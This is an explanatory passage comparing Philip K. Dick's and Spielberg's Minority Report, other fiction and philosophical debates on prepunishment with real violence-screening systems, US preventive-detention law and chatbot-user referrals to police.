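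In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allows judges to detain defendants before trial if no bail conditions would make them safe to release. The majority considered this detention regulation, not punishment. It relied on the law's safeguards, which include a prompt hearing, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses and a trial date that limits how long the detention can last. The law does not cover a chatbot user whom police have not arrested, however alarming his chats are.

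*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) went further because it allowed Kansas to commit Leroy Hendricks indefinitely after he had served his sentence for molesting children. The Court upheld the commitment by five votes to four, but the majority wrote that dangerousness "standing alone" is ordinarily not enough for indefinite commitment. The person must also have a mental condition that makes it hard to control himself, and Hendricks admitted that he couldn't control his urge to molest children when he was under stress.

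The standard of proof for civil commitment comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which a mother had asked a court to commit her son. The Court required clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a probability but less than a criminal conviction needs. One reason it accepted less than proof beyond reasonable doubt was that psychiatry is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove to that standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. That uncertainty could also have been a reason to demand stronger proof.

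Measures milder than detention need less evidence. More than twenty states let a judge temporarily take guns from someone who appears dangerous. The judge can often do this within a day and before hearing from the owner, with a full hearing later. A chatbot referral could lead to such an order, which does far less harm than detention to someone who isn't dangerous. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a related federal law that disarms people under certain domestic violence orders if a court has found that they pose a credible threat.

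The "clear and convincing" standard sets how sure a judge must be that a person is dangerous, and statutes seldom define "dangerous" as a numerical probability. A judge can therefore be quite certain that a man has a 20% chance of attacking someone, and detain him although he would probably have hurt nobody. The standard is easy to misread as a required probability of violence. If it required a 75% chance of an attack, hardly any of the instruments described earlier could justify detention for a rare act.

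## How the real systems compare with Minority Report and other fiction

Even a judge who knew that a man would kill someone next week would have to decide whether to lock him up now. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), the police have that kind of knowledge, but their commissioner is given a reason to doubt it.

### Three reports about one murder

In the story, three mutants called precogs can see a week or two ahead. They are strapped into chairs in New York and babble, and machines turn their words into punched cards that name future criminals. The police agency, Precrime, arrests the people named before they act and keeps them in a detention camp.

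John Anderton, who founded Precrime, is proud that it has cut felonies by 99.8% and that the last murder was five years ago. Then a card comes out with his own name on it, predicting that within a week he will kill Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of.

The precogs seldom agree on every detail, so Precrime relies on any two reports that match. A radio announcer in the story explains that engineers check computers this way because two machines are unlikely to make the same mistake. Donna and Mike foresaw Anderton killing Kaplan. The third precog, Jerry, foresaw him sparing Kaplan, and Precrime set this "minority report" aside.

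When Anderton listens to the recordings, he finds that each describes a different future. Jerry's report describes what happens after Anderton learns of Donna's, and Mike's describes what happens after he learns of Jerry's as well.

| Precog | What Anderton knows in the future the precog sees | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Donna | No report about himself | Kills Kaplan after learning of his plot against Precrime |
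| Jerry | Donna's report | Spares Kaplan, to protect his own job and life |
| Mike | Donna's and Jerry's reports | Kills Kaplan, to save Precrime |

Donna and Mike agree that Kaplan will die, but they foresee different situations and motives. Anderton calls their majority "an illusion". Only Mike is right, because no later report gives Anderton a reason to change his mind again. Kaplan wants to bring the army back to power and plans to use Jerry's report at a rally to prove that Precrime locks up innocent people. Anderton saves the agency by shooting him in front of the crowd, then goes into exile on another planet.

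A majority vote is good evidence only if the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of the three precogs wrongly named one harmless person in 1,000. A majority would wrongly name about three in a million if their mistakes were independent, but still one in 1,000 if they all made the same mistakes. Two reviewers who read the same chat transcript are closer to making the same mistakes than to making independent ones.

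Anderton's 99.8% also reflects only the crimes that Precrime failed to stop, not how many of the people it locked up were harmless. If the agency had locked up ten harmless people for every future criminal, the figure would be the same. Anderton partly admits the problem when he calls the crimes of the people he has arrested "absolute metaphysics", since none of them ever happened. Dick described this selective-outcome problem ten years before the Baxstrom ruling gave researchers a chance to check such predictions on real people.

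Anderton's wife Lisa, who also works for Precrime, wonders whether the people in the camp would have changed their minds too if the police had told them about the predictions. Anderton answers that this would have been too risky, and insists that his case is unique because only the commissioner can see the reports. Kaplan, by contrast, tells the rally that every prediction cancels itself out. Dick never settles the question, because nobody in the story has tried warning a suspect and waiting. American police forces have tried something similar with people at high risk of gun violence. Most of the evaluated programmes that combined a direct warning with an offer of help reduced violence, which supports Lisa's idea that a warning might change what people do.

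### The murder that the technicians deleted

Steven Spielberg's 2002 film keeps the precogs and the accused police chief but changes most of the plot. It also turns Dick's "bald, fat and old" hero into a handsome man in his thirties, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Minority Report*. The film is set in Washington in 2054, and its precogs foresee only killings. Police put the people they arrest into comas and imprison them indefinitely.

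This time the precogs foresee that Anderton will kill a stranger called Leo Crow. Precrime erases minority reports to protect its reputation for never being wrong, so Anderton searches for one that might clear him, but in his case none exists. The search leads him to Crow and to fake photographs suggesting that Crow abducted his son. Anderton nearly shoots him, then decides to arrest him instead. But someone has promised Crow's family money if he dies, so Crow brings about his own death, in much the way the precogs had seen, though they were mistaken about who would choose it. Without their prediction, Anderton would never have gone looking for Crow.

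Precrime's real flaw in the film is how it handles repeated visions. Years earlier, its director, Lamar Burgess, hired a man to kill Anne Lively and let Precrime stop the attack. Burgess then killed her himself in the same way. The precogs saw both attacks, but the technicians had learned to treat a repeated vision as an "echo" of the earlier one, so they deleted the second vision.

British police made a similar mistake without being tricked. They closed the third referral of Axel Rudakubana, later the Southport attacker, because they saw nothing new in it.

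At the end of the film the precogs foresee Burgess killing Anderton, but Burgess shoots himself instead. The government then closes Precrime and releases its prisoners.

### Foresight in fiction and guesswork in practice

In both versions of Minority Report, the police have near-perfect foresight, and the question is whether an arrest would still be just. People who run real screening systems face a more basic problem, because most of the people they flag for a rare act would never have committed it.

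| | Dick's story | The film | Real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prediction | Precogs who see the act | Precogs who see the act | Messages, police and health records, checklists |
| Certainty | Police treat it as almost certain | Police treat it as infallible | Most flags for rare violence are wrong |
| Time horizon | A week or two | Days for planned killings, much less for impulsive ones | From "imminent" danger to several years |
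| Who is screened | Apparently everyone | Everyone in the Washington area | Pupils, chatbot users, people in official records |
| What happens to the person | Detention camp | Indefinite coma | Anything from a counsellor's call to detention, usually with further legal requirements |
| How errors surface | The accused man runs the agency and can read the reports | The accused man runs the police unit and kidnaps a precog | Misses surface after attacks, while most false positives never surface |

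The precogs also see the act, including the victim, place and time, so the police know what they are trying to prevent. A reviewer at OpenAI has only the user's words and, even with the best language model, can't use them to see what the user will do.

The last row may be the most useful comparison. In both versions, the mistake comes to light because the accused person happens to have access to the system. A pupil whom Gaggle flags, or a man on a police list, can't look up the evidence against him and may not know it exists.

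### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Dick was right that telling someone a prediction can change what the person does. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), their main idea is that when people base decisions on predictions, they change the pattern the predictions describe.

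Write θ for the rule that makes the predictions, and D(θ) for how people behave once somebody uses that rule. A rule θ* is performatively stable if, for every other rule θ:

average error of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ average error of θ on D(θ*)

In other words, retraining the rule on the behaviour it has caused would not improve it.

Suppose that 30% of a group would attack someone if there were no public forecast, and that every ten percentage points of forecast risk lower the actual rate by five. A forecast of 30% brings the rate down to 15%. If the forecaster then announces 15%, people worry less and the rate rises to 22.5%. Repeated updates settle at 20%, the only forecast that matches the rate it produces.

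If people reacted three times as strongly, a forecast of 30% would prevent every attack. The forecaster would then announce 0%, and the attacks would return. His forecasts would keep jumping between 0% and 30%, much as Anderton changes his mind after each report. A forecast of 12% would come true, but he would never reach it by simply changing his forecast to match the latest attack rate.

In the milder example, the accurate forecast of 20% leaves more people dead or injured than the inaccurate forecast of 30%, which cuts the rate to 15%. So someone who wants to prevent violence may not want the most accurate forecast, though people would presumably stop believing warnings that were always too high. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* has different reasons for objecting to the search for a stable point, and recommends "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking".

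Passing a calibration test, in which about 20% of the people rated at a 20% risk attack someone, does not guarantee that a model predicts well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass a demanding version of this test after people have reacted to its predictions and still have the worst possible average error. For example, a forecast of 50% might be accurate only because publishing it made everyone 50% likely to attack.

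*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a prediction directly affects the person it is about, as it does with Anderton in *Minority Report*. Most people flagged by real software never hear about it, so any effect on them comes through officials. Chicago officers who looked for shooting suspects on a list of likely victims could make someone on it more likely to have an arrest record, even if he never learned of the list.

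### Scores and wrong suspects in other fiction

Some other stories are closer to modern screening because their machines calculate a risk from personal data instead of seeing the future.

In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), adults confide everything to a giant computer called Multivac, which calculates the probability of each future crime. Officials put a man named Joseph Manners under house arrest, but the probability of the crime goes up. The danger is actually his teenage son, Ben, whom officials missed because Multivac files children's data under their parents' names. Ben has asked Multivac how to help his father, and is following its instructions, which would destroy the machine.

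Asimov's officials have a real signal but attach it to the wrong person. School software can make the same mistake when a pupil copies someone else's threat into a document. The arrest also makes matters worse, since Ben acts only because his father is in trouble. An official might easily have taken the rising probability as a reason to respond even more harshly.

The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which began in 2012, is the closest of these works to psychological screening. Street scanners measure people's mental state and give each person a "crime coefficient". Police may stun and detain anyone who scores above 100, even if they have done nothing, and above 300 their guns switch to a lethal setting. In the first episode, a kidnapper's victim is so terrified that her score rises high enough for the police to kill her, but a new officer calms her down and the score falls. A murderer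 who feels no distress about his crimes, however, keeps a low score.

A system that treats distress as a sign of violence flags the kidnapping victim, a false positive, and misses the calm murderer, a false negative. Distress is easy to measure and has some connection with violence, but it is much more common among people who are suffering than among killers. Officials who add data on self-harm or past victimisation to a murder predictor risk the same errors.

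In *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), an algorithm chooses targets for flying gunships by going through bank records, medical histories, emails and exam results. A hidden organisation called Hydra has designed the secret project to kill millions of people who might oppose its rule, though most of the officials who know about the project believe it will stop terrorists. The algorithm may be quite accurate, but it predicts opposition to Hydra rather than violence. Real organisations can also change what they use software to look for without changing the software much, as American colleges did when they used a threat-detection service to watch student protests.

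### May the state punish a crime that hasn't happened yet?

Philosophers have argued for decades about prepunishment, or punishing someone for a crime they have not yet committed. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, credits Christopher New with starting the debate in 1992.

In New's thought experiment, Ben, an Alaskan traffic policeman, and Algy, a driver, both know that Algy will break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning. Algy offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket today, but if Ben waits, Algy will leave the country and pay nothing. New suggested that Ben could be right to issue the ticket today. He wrote that perhaps "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" stop us from punishing people in advance (quoted in Futility Closet, *Speeding Indeed*, 2025). Epistemic constraints are limits on what we can know.

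Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still decide not to speed, and that punishing him now would disregard his ability to choose. Smilansky thought we should respect this "window of moral opportunity" even if we were sure what Algy would do. New answered that if Ben knows Algy won't change his mind, waiting to punish him is an empty gesture.

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman sides with New. Suppose Algy had a time machine and could go back to prevent his past speeding, but never will. Nobody would think this made it wrong to punish him for that speeding. So Smilansky has to explain why an unused chance to avoid a future offence should protect Algy from punishment when an unused chance to undo a past one doesn't.

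Kaiserman also rejects the objection that prepunishment always punishes the innocent. If "innocent" only means that someone has not committed the crime yet, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. He points out that a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before setting off, because of what he is about to do.

If Ben knows the future, New's answer is hard to refute. But Smilansky's window matters more as Ben becomes less certain, because Algy might then use it to change his mind. A reviewer who is wrong about 99% of the people they flag knows far less than Ben, and New accepted that we may never know enough to practise prepunishment.

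Ben would need more than an ordinary forecast. Tomlin suggests that Ben would have to know whether Algy will speed if punished and whether he will speed if not punished, and should punish him only if the answer is yes in both cases. Otherwise the punishment might cause the offence. Kaiserman gives the example of Rosie, who is so angry about going to jail for a future assault on Jim that she assaults him when she gets out.

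Tomlin describes, without endorsing, how retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, could see advance punishment as suffering that the offender will later deserve. On this view, the punishment is unjust until the person commits the crime. If the prediction is a false positive, the person never commits it and the punishment remains unjust.

Strictly speaking, Precrime doesn't practise prepunishment. Kaiserman notes that the agency aims to prevent the crime, and if it succeeds, there is no crime to punish. Its camp holds people in preventive detention, even though its officials call them guilty. So someone can reject New's argument and still think the state may sometimes detain a dangerous person, or accept the argument and still object to the camp.

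Greene (2021), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, defines prepunishment more widely, to include punishment for crimes a person *would* commit. He argues that Dick's cases are equivalent to some real punishments for attempted crimes, and concludes that if prepunishment is wrong, the law on attempts needs to change. The comparison works best for someone the police stop at the last moment, when he could still have changed his mind. It is harder to apply to Anderton, who had taken no step towards killing Kaplan and had not heard of him when the card came out.

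The dispute also involves free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Smilansky argued in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) that compatibilists have no principled way to resist prepunishment, which he considered a serious objection to their view. Beebee replied that common sense is less hostile to acting on foreknowledge than Smilansky supposed, since prosecutors can already act on reasonable beliefs about what will happen if they don't intervene.

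### Zedner's pre-crime society

The Oxford criminologist Lucia Zedner used Dick's word "pre-crime" to describe a change in real criminal justice. The older system treats crime as a wrong and responds after somebody has committed it. *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (Zedner, 2007) describes an emerging society that treats crime as a risk or a potential loss, acts before it happens and sells security for profit. Zedner acknowledges that the contrast oversimplifies. *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism* (McCulloch and Pickering, 2009) applies her idea to terrorism and distinguishes pre-crime from ordinary crime prevention. Better street lighting, for example, prevents crime without treating anyone as a suspect.

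Her account fits the companies that sell scanning software to schools and advertise the lives they have saved. It fits AI companies less well. They report users mainly because their own product might help someone commit violence, and because they could then be sued.

Zedner has also warned against using the word "pre-crime" too casually, because it describes something as a crime before anyone has committed it. Her examples include real laws as well as predictions. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, buying a map can be an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the buyer intends to prepare for terrorism. This law can apply long before any attack, but prosecutors still have to prove an act and an intention, and a risk score is not proof of either.

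### When headlines mention Minority Report

Journalists often use Dick's title for real systems. The Verge headlined its 2014 article on Chicago's list "The minority report", and many newspapers made the comparison when Britain's homicide project became public in 2025.

The comparison with Minority Report is useful when police act against someone because of what they expect him to do. It fits Pasco County, where deputies kept visiting a teenager at home because a system had labelled him a prolific offender. It also draws attention to secrecy, and to agencies that count the crimes they say they have prevented.

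The comparison with Minority Report gives the software too much credit. Readers who picture precogs may assume that the program is nearly always right and that the only question is whether liberty matters more than safety. If nearly everyone the program flags is harmless, the police may be restricting liberty without gaining much safety. The comparison probably suits vendors, because it draws attention to free will and away from their false-positive rates.

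The comparison also blurs the difference between predictions and threats. The Florida woman, for example, is charged over words she allegedly typed to Claude, not over a crime that someone predicted she would commit. Most people flagged by real systems face something much milder than a detention camp or an induced coma, so an argument against Precrime does not automatically apply to a counsellor's phone call.

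Real systems also produce minority reports when staff disagree about a case. Some OpenAI employees wanted to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, and a police assessor wanted a panel to consider Rudakubana. In Dick's story the discarded report would have cleared the suspect, but in both of these cases the overruled staff saw the danger. Nobody knows how many other employees have raised similar alarms about people who turned out to be harmless. Companies and police forces could find out by recording every disagreement and checking later who was right.
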